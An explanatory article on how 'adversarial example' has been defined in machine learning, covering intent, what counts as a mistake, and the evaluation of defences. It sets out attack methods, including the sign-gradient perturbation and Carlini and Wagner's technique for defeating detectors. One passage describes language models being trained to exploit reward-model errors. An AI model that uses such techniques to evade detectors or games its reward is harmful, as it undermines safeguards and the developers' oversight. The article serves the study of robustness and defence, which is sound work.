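# Defining adversarial examples: intent, mistakes and the rules of the game

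## What adversarial examples are and how the definition changed

An adversarial example is, roughly, an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the standard illustration, a researcher changes the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by an amount too small to see, and an image-recognition network that labelled the original "panda" labels the altered copy "gibbon" with high confidence. Since 2013, researchers have published many such attacks and defences against them, and have presented much of this work as computer security research.

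Researchers disagree about whether the change to an adversarial example has to be small, and about whether an input that fails to fool the model still counts. Only some definitions mention an attacker. The choice of definition matters in practice because it determines which inputs are covered when a team claims to have defended a model against adversarial examples.

### Classifiers, test error and perturbations

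Most of the work concerns classifiers, which are functions that take an input and return one label from a fixed list. For an image, the input $x$ is a long list of numbers (the pixel values) and the label is something like "panda". A training procedure adjusts the function's parameters $\theta$, which are also numbers, using a large collection of labelled examples called the training data. It does this to lower a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, which is high when the model's output for $x$ is far from the correct label $y$. A neural network is a function of this kind built from many layers of simpler functions.

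Developers then check the result on test data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. The share that the model gets wrong is its test error. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in their survey *Adversarial Examples*, spell out the assumption behind that figure. Every example, in training and testing alike, comes from the same source, and no example carries information about any other. Statisticians call such examples "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. If the assumption holds, a low test error is good evidence that the model will do well on new inputs. The assumption often fails for ordinary reasons; Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, mention a change of camera. An attacker can do far more damage by searching for inputs on which the model does badly and sending them as often as they like.

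One way to search for adversarial examples is to start from an ordinary input $x$ and add a small change $\eta$, called a perturbation, giving $\tilde{x} = x + \eta$. Researchers usually cap the perturbation's size at some maximum $\epsilon$. The most common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel, so the cap, written $\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, allows every pixel to change by up to $\epsilon$.

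In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the text of a keynote lecture, Ian Goodfellow (2018) says the cap is there to make altered images easier to label, and calls it a common misconception that the cap is a stealth requirement. To mark a model's answer wrong, a tester has to know the right answer, and paying people to label every altered image is slow and expensive. If the altered image is close enough to a photograph with a known label, the tester can reuse that label. Goodfellow would rather test models on every possible input, if there were a way to label them all.

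The panda comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a picture and computed the gradient of the cost with respect to its pixels, which gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a slight change makes the model's answer worse. They discarded the sizes, kept the signs, and moved each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the bad direction:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

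They used $\epsilon = 0.007$, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the altered copy a gibbon. It had labelled the original correctly, according to the caption in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review that reprints the picture.

The 2014 paper uses a linear model to explain why such a small change matters. The model multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, then moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. Even when $\epsilon$ is small, the total shift can be large, because an image has many pixels and their shifts all add up in the same direction. In a test, a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong and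 99% of the altered ones. The test used $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, a noticeable change that leaves the digits readable.

### From evasion to "adversarial examples"

People were fooling classifiers on purpose before the term existed. Serban and colleagues date the first academic work to 2004, when researchers got past linear spam filters by editing the body of the e-mail. Security researchers called this evasion. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, extended it to neural networks and other nonlinear models. Their attacker has a malicious file $x^0$ and looks for the version of it that seems least malicious to the classifier:

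$$x^* = \arg\min_x \hat{g}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

Here $\hat{g}$ is the attacker's estimate of the classifier's score, and $d_{\max}$ limits how far the altered file may be from the original. The panda example also limits the change, but Biggio and colleagues say that the distance here should reflect the attacker's effort. A spammer, for example, can alter only so many words before the message stops making sense. In the paper's main experiment, on malicious PDF files, the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal tends to corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier that the attacker knew fully.

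The paper uses the term "attack samples" and defines no special class of inputs. It didn't need to, because it described an attacker with a goal, some knowledge of the system and limited powers, and an attack sample was whatever that attacker sent. In their 2017 retrospective *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Fabio Roli nonetheless claim that their group produced the first "adversarial examples" on handwritten digits against nonlinear learners.

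The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which went online late the same year. Their question was how neural networks represent images. A network that recognises objects well ought not to change its answer when the picture changes imperceptibly, and they found that it did. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce that label:

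$$\min \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition only keeps the pixel values within their valid range. An exact solution is hard to compute, but an approximate search worked for every network and every sample they tried. Random noise did much less harm. On handwritten digits, computed distortions with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

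They used "adversarial example" to mean an input produced by this search, so the definition required the change to the input to be small. It also required the label to be wrong, since the search stops only when the model mislabels the input. It didn't require an attacker, because the optimisation runs the same way whoever uses it and for whatever purpose.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the word "intentionally" a year later. In their definition, an adversarial example is a dataset example altered by "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", which the model then gets wrong with high confidence. "Intentionally" describes the perturbation rather than anyone's motive. It reads most naturally as a contrast with noise, meaning that someone computed the change for maximum damage instead of drawing it at random.

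OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a blog post of 24 February by Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and four others, opens with the definition that later authors took up. It defines adversarial examples as inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The change no longer has to be small, and the input no longer has to start from an existing image. "Intentionally" now describes what the attacker does, where it used to describe how the perturbation was calculated. The post doesn't mention that the definition has changed, and a reader could easily miss it because the illustrations are still altered inputs: the panda, a printed and photographed picture of a washer that a classifier labels "safe", and a stop sign with stickers or paint on it.

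Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), again including Goodfellow, adopted this definition the following year in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and made its implications explicit. They wrote that the literature had no consistent definition and that this one was broader than most recent usage. It requires that an adversary supplied the input, "not that the example itself is somehow special". The breadth suited their later argument that most defence papers studied attackers nobody had encountered in practice. Shortly afterwards, however, they restate the definition inconsistently, as examples "constructed by an adversary, intended to cause harm". An adversary can supply an input without constructing it, and many mistakes harm no one.

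### Which definition people use

Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, call the 2017 sentence a common overarching definition, but the eleven others they quote in an appendix differ from one another. Six, on a plain reading, require the change to be small, subtle or undetectable. Only Ebrahimi and colleagues come close to OpenAI's wording. They describe inputs "maliciously designed to cause poor performance" and set no limit on how the attacker makes them. Samanta and Mehta require a sample to look to humans as if it belongs to one class while the model puts it in another.

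Two entries don't fit the panda example well. Jia and Liang add a whole sentence to a paragraph that a model must answer questions about, a change that is neither small nor hidden. Dasgupta and colleagues reorder the words of a sentence so that its logical relation to another sentence changes. This changes the correct answer too, whereas the altered panda image still shows a panda.

Nine of the eleven definitions come from papers on text, where a "small" change has no obvious measure, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Still, the definitions show that in 2018 two authors could use "adversarial example" to mean things that hardly overlapped.

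Papers from 2026 still define the term differently. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with essentially the 2013 definition, a natural-looking input made by applying a small, well-crafted perturbation to a real one to get a wrong output, and uses a panda as its example. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) tested a network that stands in for human observers when hospitals tune the settings of CT scanners. They describe adversarial examples as inputs "intentionally crafted to mislead deep learning models", which is close to OpenAI's phrase, but add in the same sentence that these inputs are made through small, often imperceptible changes to correctly classified data.

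Serban and colleagues had made the same combination in 2018. Their abstract defines adversarial examples by intent alone, but in their background section they write that the literature requires the perturbation to be as small as possible, and they criticize this requirement for creating misconceptions about security. The 2017 sentence seems to have broadened the term more in papers' introductions than in their experiments.

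### Goodfellow's three glosses

In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow acknowledged that the community had no standard definition. Because he had coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, he felt "somewhat within my rights to push a definition". He promoted OpenAI's definition and added three comments.

His first comment is that an adversarial example doesn't have to involve a perturbation. He says the original paper used the term for small changes to clean images, but usage had since broadened. He gives the example of a photo he took with his phone of an apple in a mesh bag, which a state-of-the-art vision model tagged only as "material". He counts the picture as an adversarial example because he deliberately looked for a strange setting that would fool the model. If a shopper had taken the same picture without that intent, the model's mistake would be an ordinary error under this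 definition. Whether that distinction is sensible depends on what intent adds, which is discussed in "Intentionally designed by an attacker".

The second comment is that a mistake is a departure from the truth about the input, not from what people perceive. Human labels may be the best approximation available in object recognition, but people also make mistakes and fall for illusions, and Goodfellow hopes for systems that are harder to fool than a person. This distinction matters for *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, because nobody could make an adversarial example for humans if the definition required the output to differ from the human answer. Elsayed and colleagues also reject imperceptibility as part of the definition, because changing how a person classifies a picture changes what the person perceives.

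Henderson and colleagues are less sure that truth and perception can be separated so cleanly. The labels in an image dataset record what people thought the pictures showed, and there is usually no separately verified truth to check them against.

The third comment is that an attacker intends an adversarial example to fool the model, but "does not necessarily succeed". Goodfellow includes this because researchers want to report an error rate on adversarial examples. If only successful attempts counted, that rate would be 100% for every model by definition, and no one could use it to tell a good defence from a useless one.

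The error rates in the 2014 paper only make sense if failed attempts count as adversarial examples. A network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples made with the sign method. A network of the same kind misclassified 17.9% after adversarial training, which means training on such inputs with their correct labels. Both rates include failed attempts in the denominator, but the paper's abstract, read strictly, excludes them, because it says that the perturbed input results in an incorrect answer. Evidently the paper was already using the term more loosely than it had defined it.

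Not everyone has followed Goodfellow here. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), which tries to formalize the study of attackers' knowledge, defines an adversarial example as an input "specifically crafted to successfully trigger" an incorrect answer from a learned model. This definition keeps the purpose and also requires the input to succeed.

This definition is workable if its users count attempts and report the share that succeed, which is as informative as an error rate. Balli and colleagues, for example, report the fraction of perturbed inputs that cause a wrong prediction. For one strong attack on the classification task, adversarial training cut that fraction from close to 50% to 7%.

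The two conventions differ in what makes an input an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits so that they fooled one small network every time, but a slightly larger network misclassified only 6.6% of them. Suppose the attacker had been targeting the larger network all along and used the smaller one for practice. If success is required, over nine in ten of those digits were not adversarial examples against the larger network, and a later update to that network could turn some of them into adversarial examples without any change to the digits. On Goodfellow's reading, all of them qualified from the moment the attacker made them. His convention is more convenient for measuring defences, but someone investigating a break-in may care only about the inputs that worked.

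### Four conditions in one sentence

The 2017 definition packs four conditions into a single sentence, and each can fail without the others.

1. **There is an input to a model.** Goodfellow uses this to set adversarial examples apart from training-set poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the data from which the model learns, and from model theft, where the attacker sends queries in order to build a copy. The condition puts no limit on what the input looks like or on how far it lies from any other input.
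2. **There is an attacker.** For the panda, the attackers were three researchers at Google, one of whom had helped to design the network they attacked. If they qualify, then "attacker" covers people who wish the system well.
3. **The attacker designed the input intentionally.** A computed perturbation is design in the full sense. With the apple in the mesh bag, Goodfellow arranged or found a scene and left every pixel to the camera, so the word has to stretch to cover selection.
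4. **The aim is a mistake by the model.** The mistake need not happen, but the attacker must be aiming at an answer that is in fact wrong, and so there has to be a right one. For a photograph of a panda that is no trouble. For a summary or a translation, where many different outputs may be acceptable, it is much harder to say what the attacker was trying to bring about.

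## Intentionally designed by an attacker: what intent adds and what it hides

Under the 2017 definition, an input is adversarial because of what somebody was trying to do with it. The model receives the input without that history. The difficulty takes three steps to state:

1. A trained model with fixed parameters computes its output from the input and nothing else.
2. Two people can supply the same input, one of them to cause an error and the other for an unrelated reason.
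3. So neither the input nor the output settles whether the input is an adversarial example. That depends on its provenance, meaning where it came from and why somebody supplied it.

### Identical inputs with different histories

The claim that the output depends only on the input needs qualifying for some systems. Some add random noise before they classify an image, but the noise doesn't depend on the sender's motives. Others keep earlier messages or log each account's queries. For these, "input" has to mean everything the system has received, and the argument applies to that longer record. An honest user and an attacker are less likely to produce the same long record, but they could.

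Two people can supply the same input even when it contains a computed perturbation. No camera will produce the altered panda by accident, but a person can copy it. A lecturer who uploads the altered panda to a photo album with automatic tags supplies the same pixels that the researchers computed, without intending to cause a wrong tag.

The lecturer's panda also exposes an ambiguity. OpenAI's definition depends on who designed the input, but Gilmer and colleagues, who adopt it, explain it in terms of who supplied the input. The difference rarely shows in a laboratory, where the same people do both. The lecturer's copy is adversarial by OpenAI's wording but ordinary by Gilmer's explanation. If an adversary sends an unaltered photograph because she knows the model gets it wrong, the photograph is adversarial by Gilmer's explanation but ordinary by OpenAI's wording, because nobody designed it.

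If an adversarial example must be intentionally designed by an attacker, no test can reliably identify one from the input and the model's output alone. Suppose a test $g(x, f(x))$ returns "adversarial" or "ordinary", and an attacker and an innocent user both send $x$. The test returns the same verdict for both, but the definition requires different ones, so the test is wrong about one of them. Giving the test the correct answer $y$ as well would let it detect whether the model made a mistake, but not whether anyone intended that mistake.

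### The apple in the mesh bag

Goodfellow uses his photograph of an apple in a mesh bag in two ways in a single lecture. He first shows it on a slide about the limits of benchmarks, as an example of the unusual pictures that ordinary people take with their phones, whereas test data are not very diverse. Four slides later, he counts it as an adversarial example because he had been looking for a failure.

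Nothing about the picture changed between the two slides. His family could tell it showed fruit, and their top guess was apple. The model did better on a blurred copy, which it tagged as "still life photography", so he concluded that the bag was distracting it. All of this would be as true if a shopper had taken the picture to remember what to buy. In both cases, an engineer fixing the model would probably collect more pictures of things in bags.

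Intent affects which inputs to expect next. If such pictures come only from shoppers, the model will fail about as often as people photograph fruit in nets. But someone who looks for failures and benefits from them can send the same picture every time. Knowing the intent therefore helps predict future inputs and decide what to do about the sender, such as blocking or prosecuting them.

In a lecture, Goodfellow compared an undefended image classifier with one hardened by a method called ALP, which did better on attacked images and worse on clean ones. When all errors are equally bad, ALP is the better choice only if the operator expects at least about 7.1% of inputs to be attacks. He adds that this share may depend on the choice of model, since people may attack a more vulnerable one more often. The operator can't estimate the share from individual images alone, and has to know something about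 who uses the system and what they stand to gain.

### Forged banknotes

Many coherent concepts also depend on how a thing came about. Whether a banknote is counterfeit depends on who made it and on what authority. If a thief printed extra notes on the mint's own press, they would be counterfeit even though no examination of the paper would show it.

Gilmer and colleagues accept this openly. Other researchers rely on an input's history without discussing it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call an input natural if it "was benignly created", which defines even ordinary images by their origin. The definition in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* uses the words "in fact a result of", so it also depends on origin, as a definition of forgery would.

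The comparison with forgery shows that the intent-based definition is coherent, but not that it suits every purpose people use it for, because banknotes differ from model inputs in two ways.

One difference between counterfeit banknotes and adversarial images is that the issuer decides what genuine notes look like. It can add watermarks and threads that are expensive to copy and that a cashier can check for. Nobody controls how all genuine photographs are made, so they share no watermark whose absence would reveal an attacker's image.

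The other is that a counterfeit note is bad because of its history. Even a perfect one adds to the money supply without authority. But a car that fails to recognise a stop sign is equally dangerous to its passengers whether a vandal or a storm damaged the sign, although the difference matters to the police.

The definition can't be used to detect adversarial inputs, because it depends on the attacker's intent, which the input need not reveal. It also can't measure how good a model is, because the number of adversarial examples a model has been given depends on how many people have attacked it. A terrible model that nobody attacks has been given none. Researchers instead fix an attack procedure and report the error rate it produces. This is a sensible measurement, but the error rate depends on the model and the procedure, and it would be the same if the person running the procedure didn't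 intend to fool anything.

### Statistical traces and adaptive attackers

A defender might accept all this and answer that detection doesn't need certainty. Attackers and honest users could in principle send the same image, but in practice they send different ones. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that come from attackers, and let $p_A(x)$ and $p_H(x)$ be the probabilities that an attacker and an honest user send $x$. Then the probability that a given $x$ is an attack is

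$$P(\text{attack} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p_A(x)}{\pi\, p_A(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_H(x)}$$

If the panda with its computed perturbation is far more common among attackers, a detector can flag it and usually be right.

This reasoning is sound for a fixed attack procedure. Gilmer and colleagues explain that any procedure that ignores the defender's model defines a distribution over inputs. The defender can collect samples from it and train on them, and Goodfellow says the defender usually wins in that case. But the attacker chooses $p_A$, and an attacker who knows the detector can search for inputs that fool the classifier and that the detector labels as honest. When the defender retrains, the attacker searches again, so there is no stable distribution to learn. Who wins depends on the order of play, which "The 2018 proposal to state the rules of the game" treats as one of the rules.

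Carlini and Wagner tested this in 2017 on ten detection methods from seven papers. They tried each method against an attacker who didn't know about the detector and, if that attack failed, against one who knew everything about it. In some tests, the attacker knew how the defender had trained the detector but had no access to the trained detector itself.

One of the methods, by Grosse and colleagues, trained the classifier to put adversarial examples in an extra class of their own. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack algorithm on the defended model and succeeded every time. The defence increased the average distance between the original and altered images by about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

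A method by Gong and colleagues used a separate network as the detector, so the attack had to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner combined them into one function, $G$. It keeps the classifier's scores $s_1(x), \dots, s_N(x)$ for the $N$ ordinary classes and adds one more class for adversarial images. If $d(x)$ is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector judges an image adversarial, then the score of the extra class is

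$$s_{N+1}(x) = \bigl(1 + d(x)\bigr)\, \max_{k \le N} s_k(x)$$

When the detector flags an image, $G$ gives the extra class $N+1$ the highest score. An image that $G$ assigns to an ordinary class has therefore passed the detector, and if that class is wrong, the classifier has misclassified it too. Carlini and Wagner ran their existing attack algorithm on $G$, and it again succeeded every time, at an average distance of 2.31.

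The results were worse on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs for which neither group had claimed robustness. To catch 70% of the attacks, the detector also had to flag 40% of the ordinary images, even when the attacker was unaware of it. If one input in a hundred were an attack, an operator would see about 57 false alarms for each attack caught.

Of the ten methods, five gave no extra protection against an attacker who knew about them, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The detectors had learned patterns produced by particular attack algorithms, and Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

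*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen later defences, published between 2018 and 2020 and including some that were not detectors, and found that adaptive attacks could also break all of them.

Work on detectors continues in 2026, with stricter tests. *GraphRectify* (2026) transfers detectors from one network to another, and its final evaluation uses attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that detectors may look effective against fixed attacks but fail once the attacker includes the detector's score in the search. It adds that against a fully informed attacker, detecting altered inputs can remain as difficult as classifying them correctly. If so, a detector may only move the problem to a second model.

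*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) supports this with evidence from deployed systems with millions of users, to which Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access. They write that defenders find it hard to tell whether a model's inputs are "novel, but real, phenomena" or an attack. They want systems to reject invalid inputs, such as a printed or projected road sign in front of a self-driving car, but found that for many applications nobody has defined validity well. The filters they saw were less robust than the models behind them, and they expect attackers to be able to fool the filters too.

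Their road-sign rule is useful partly because it doesn't mention intent, so a car's makers can write it without knowing what anyone was trying to do. The rule would reject both a sign projected by an attacker and a stop sign on a pedestrian's T-shirt, and the car shouldn't brake for either.

Evtimov and colleagues also noticed that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component of the system. Repeated attempts leave evidence that no single image contains. Stateful detectors compare each query with earlier ones and flag runs of near-identical images, which an attacker may send while searching for one that fools the model. Such a run is evidence of what someone did, so it comes closer to establishing provenance than inspecting any single image does.

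Defining adversarial examples by intent also has limits. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), an adaptive attack called OARS still produced adversarial examples against the proposed detector, but only by adding a lot of noise. The paper says this "defeats the purpose of an adversarial attack". That is true if adversarial examples have to be subtle. But under the 2017 definition, the purpose is to cause a mistake, so a noisy image that causes one still achieves that purpose.

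An attacker can also prepare images on other networks before querying the target. Goodfellow's lecture reproduces an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who built images to fool four networks at once and then tested them on a fifth that they had not used to build the images. The fifth network's accuracy was between 0% and 6%, depending on which network they had held back. An attacker with images like these may need only one query, so there would be no series of queries to detect.

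### Photographs selected for the errors they cause

The definition's word "designed" is also hard to apply to ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 unaltered photographs introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of those classes for which a confusion would be a bad mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a candle.

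They downloaded pictures from sites including Flickr and iNaturalist, where people post photographs of wildlife. They ran each picture through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, in ten different crops. If either version got any crop right, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, they discarded the picture. To keep the errors varied, they then let each confusion appear at most 15 times, and they picked clear pictures by hand from what was left. Of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs they started with, 8,925 remained after the classifier test, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 after the selection by hand.

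A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% of ImageNet-A right, while ordinary classifiers get at least 90% on the usual ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students got about 90% of ImageNet-A right. ResNet-50's low score is partly a result of the selection, which kept pictures based on ResNet-50's errors. DenseNet-121's score of around 2% is more telling, because that network played no part in the selection. An adversarially trained model did no better, scoring 1.68%.

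These figures are now far out of date. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports scores on ImageNet-A of 92.6% for its largest model and 90.5% for a large SigLIP2 model. Both models were tested "zero-shot", meaning that they matched each picture to written class names without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. Small models of the same generation scored between 45% and 62%. In *IronViT* (2026), models from these two families still had the highest average zero-shot scores on a group of tests that includes ImageNet-A. Some of the gain may come from models having seen the photographs in training, since they learn from billions of web images and the photographs were on the public web, but that seems unlikely to explain a rise from 2% to over 90%.

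Hendrycks and colleagues quote the intent-based definition and say that people may choose real-world images adversarially. They therefore treat selection as a kind of design, as Goodfellow did with the apple. The dragonfly photograph is then a real example of one input with two histories. A classifier's mistake on it was an ordinary error when a naturalist posted it, but the same file became an adversarial example when Hendrycks and colleagues picked it because a classifier got it wrong.

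Teachers and testers choose hard cases all the time. If that counts as "designing" them, any test set built around a model's known failures consists of adversarial examples. It is also unclear which model the examples must be designed to fool. Hendrycks and colleagues selected the ImageNet-A images against two ResNet-50s, before Perception Encoder existed. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) doesn't mention an attacker and describes ImageNet-A as natural images "that standard models fail to classify". This avoids the question of intent, but it makes the description depend on which models are standard at the time, and by 2025 the best ones no longer failed on these images.

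### A handcart full of phones

In 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert presented *Google Maps Hacks*, for which he had pulled a handcart of 99 smartphones along nearly empty streets. Google Maps, which estimates traffic partly from the movement of phones, showed the streets as jammed.

Weckert plainly intended the error and designed the means of causing it, but it is harder to say what the input was. He altered no files, and each phone accurately reported its location and speed. The mistake arose when the service combined these reports and treated a crowd of slow phones as a line of slow cars. If there was an adversarial example here, it was the whole pattern of reports from 99 phones over the length of a walk.

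If a bus carrying several dozen passengers crawled along an empty street, their phones could send much the same reports as those in the cart, and the service could draw the same false conclusion. That would be an ordinary error. The reports needn't match exactly, because a traffic service has to work from summaries such as the number and speed of phones on a stretch of road, and those could easily be the same.

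The cart and the bus probably also have the same remedy. If dozens of phones stay within a few metres of one another for several streets, the service could count them as one vehicle. Trying only to recognise artists with handcarts would be harder and would leave the error caused by bus passengers in place. Intent is useful for judging whether to expect more handcarts, for example from residents who want to divert traffic from their street.

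### Errors that an optimiser finds

Sometimes a search finds a model's errors although no person wants them found. Developers of language models often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The reward model is imperfect, so its score is the true quality of an answer plus an error:

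$$\hat{R}(x) = R(x) + e(x)$$

An optimiser that looks for the highest $\hat{R}(x)$ will favour both high-quality answers and answers with a large positive error $e(x)$, because both raise the score equally. If the raters slightly preferred longer answers, the reward model may overrate length, and continued training can make answers longer without making them better. As the optimiser searches harder, more of the gain in score can come from $e(x)$.

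Two conditions fail here, because there is no attacker and nobody is aiming for a mistake. The developers want the reward model to be right and are worse off when it isn't. Yet the process closely resembles the one that produced the panda. In both, an algorithm changes something, in one or more steps, in the direction that a model's own calculations indicate, and reaches a point where the model is badly wrong. For the same reason, the 2013 definition by Szegedy and colleagues did not require an attacker.

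Gilmer and colleagues call adversarial robustness an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. But they say that the phrase "adversarial example" requires "a clear concept of an adversary", and a reward model in training has no adversary in any ordinary sense.

One could call the optimiser the attacker. *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems* (2021) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier defines "hacking" broadly, as exploiting a system in a way that follows the rules but subverts their intent, and that he describes specialised AI that finds vulnerabilities without human intervention. His definition depends on the intent of the people who made the rules and doesn't require the exploiter to have any.

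Counting optimisers as attackers would keep the reward-model errors with the panda, where they seem to belong, but it would change the definition. "Intentionally designed to cause a mistake" would have to mean something like "produced by a search that does better when the model makes a mistake", which describes a process rather than a purpose. The original wording groups the panda with the apple in the mesh bag, because somebody wanted each of them to fool a model, and separates it from the reward-model errors, which arise in nearly the same way as the panda. That grouping is probably wrong for someone trying to work out why a model fails.

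### Makers with defensible aims

The word "attacker" suggests a wrongdoer, but some people who try to fool models aren't wrongdoers. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, give the example of face recognition, which can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. They also describe photographers who may want to alter their pictures of protests before posting them, so that software can't identify the people shown. A project called EqualAIs offers a similar way to alter photos, making software less likely to detect a face at all.

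These photographers fully satisfy the 2017 definition because they supply an input they designed to make the model give a wrong answer. "Attacker" suggests wrongdoing, which does not apply to them, so here it has to mean anyone who wants the model to fail, whatever the reason. Gilmer and colleagues also use a looser wording, "intended to cause harm", which does not fit the photographers because they are trying to prevent harm to other people.

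On the neutral reading, making a system more robust can also do harm. Albert and colleagues mention a 2019 announcement by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, that machine learning must be "incapable of being deceived", and object that it never specifies by whom. They imagine a state that uses face recognition against a peaceful protest. The protesters put on masks, so the state adopts software that can recognise covered faces. The protesters switch to specially patterned clothing and glasses, and the state responds with better defences and finally identifies people by their gait or irises. Each of the state's changes makes its system more robust, and the protesters end up under closer surveillance than before. Evtimov and colleagues concede that their own recommendations could also strengthen face recognition for illegitimate surveillance.

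Unlike the protesters, researchers who attack a system in order to improve it, such as those who made the panda, have no quarrel with its operator. They intend each mistake they cause, but hope that the model will make fewer in future. If the word "attacker" required a real conflict of interest, much of the published research on adversarial examples would involve no attackers.

Motives can also be mixed. A protester may wear a scarf because of the cold, tear gas and cameras, and any one of these reasons might have been enough. The definition doesn't specify how much of the purpose has to concern the model. A court could question the protester and reach a view, but the camera records the same covered face whatever the motive.

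## What counts as a mistake

The 2017 definition requires the attacker to intend to cause a mistake. A mistake is an answer that differs from the correct one, and there are at least four ways to decide which answer is correct. These usually agree on ordinary photographs, so researchers can report a test error without saying which one they mean.

### One photograph, four answers

A camera on the front of a car might photograph a junction where somebody has pulled a black plastic bag over the stop sign. The sign's outline shows faintly through the plastic.

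| Standard | What settles the answer | Answer for this picture |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | What people say when they look at the picture | "Covered road sign" |
| Truth about the object | What is there, whether or not the picture shows it | "Stop sign" |
| The designer's specification | What the developers want the model to report | "No sign", if they want only signs that a driver could read |
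| Regularities in the training data | Which label usually goes with patterns like these | "Rubbish bag", if most black plastic in the training pictures was rubbish |

A model that labels the picture "rubbish bag" is wrong by three of these standards and right by the other. If the developers had instead wanted the model to report where the car has to stop, the right answer for the same picture would have been "stop here".

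Goodfellow judges mistakes against an "absolute standard of correct behavior", which could be the truth about the object or the designer's specification. The two coincide for some tasks. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* gives the example of deciding whether a number is prime, where the developers want the model to give the mathematically correct answer. The two standards differ for the sign under the bag, and the word "absolute" doesn't settle which one to use.

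### Fooling people with a brief glimpse

Elsayed and colleagues reject human judgement as the standard because it would rule out adversarial examples for humans. If someone altered a picture of a spider so that people called it a snake, "snake" would be correct by that standard.

The argument refutes the simplest version of the human standard. A more careful version would define the correct answer as the one people give in good light with plenty of time, so a hurried person could be wrong. Elsayed and colleagues do something close to this. They count an altered image as misclassified if the answer differs from the label people gave the original, and they assume that their small changes don't affect the true class. They admit that an altered image probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any real scene, and that it is "philosophically difficult" to say what its class is.

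Their experiment tested whether images built to fool vision models also fool people. They optimised each image against ten models at once, much as Liu and colleagues had done with four. They added a layer to the front of each model to blur the picture towards its edges, roughly as the human eye does. Pixel brightness changed by up to 32 steps on a 255-step scale, enough for people to notice.

Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random patterns. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session. Because the exposure was short, people made errors even on unaltered pictures, so a small effect could show up in their accuracy.

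Besides the clean and altered pictures, the sessions included a control in which the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. The perturbation was then just as large but no longer lined up with the picture. This control changed the answers of two further vision models on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the attack images fooled those models 57% to 89% of the time.

Most people did worse on the attack images than on clean ones: 29 of 35 with cats and dogs, 19 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 21 of 32 with vegetables. The numbers who did worse on the attack images than on the upside-down control were 22, 16 and 23. Those counts alone are modest evidence, since chance would often produce something like 22 out of 35. Averaged over all trials, the difference from the control was clear for cats and dogs and for vegetables (p < 0.001), and borderline for spiders and snakes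 (p = 0.05).

Another part of the experiment is more persuasive. The researchers took a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, altered it towards "dog", and made people choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups, people chose the class the attack targeted more than half the time. A perturbation that only made pictures harder to see would not have pushed their choices in a particular direction.

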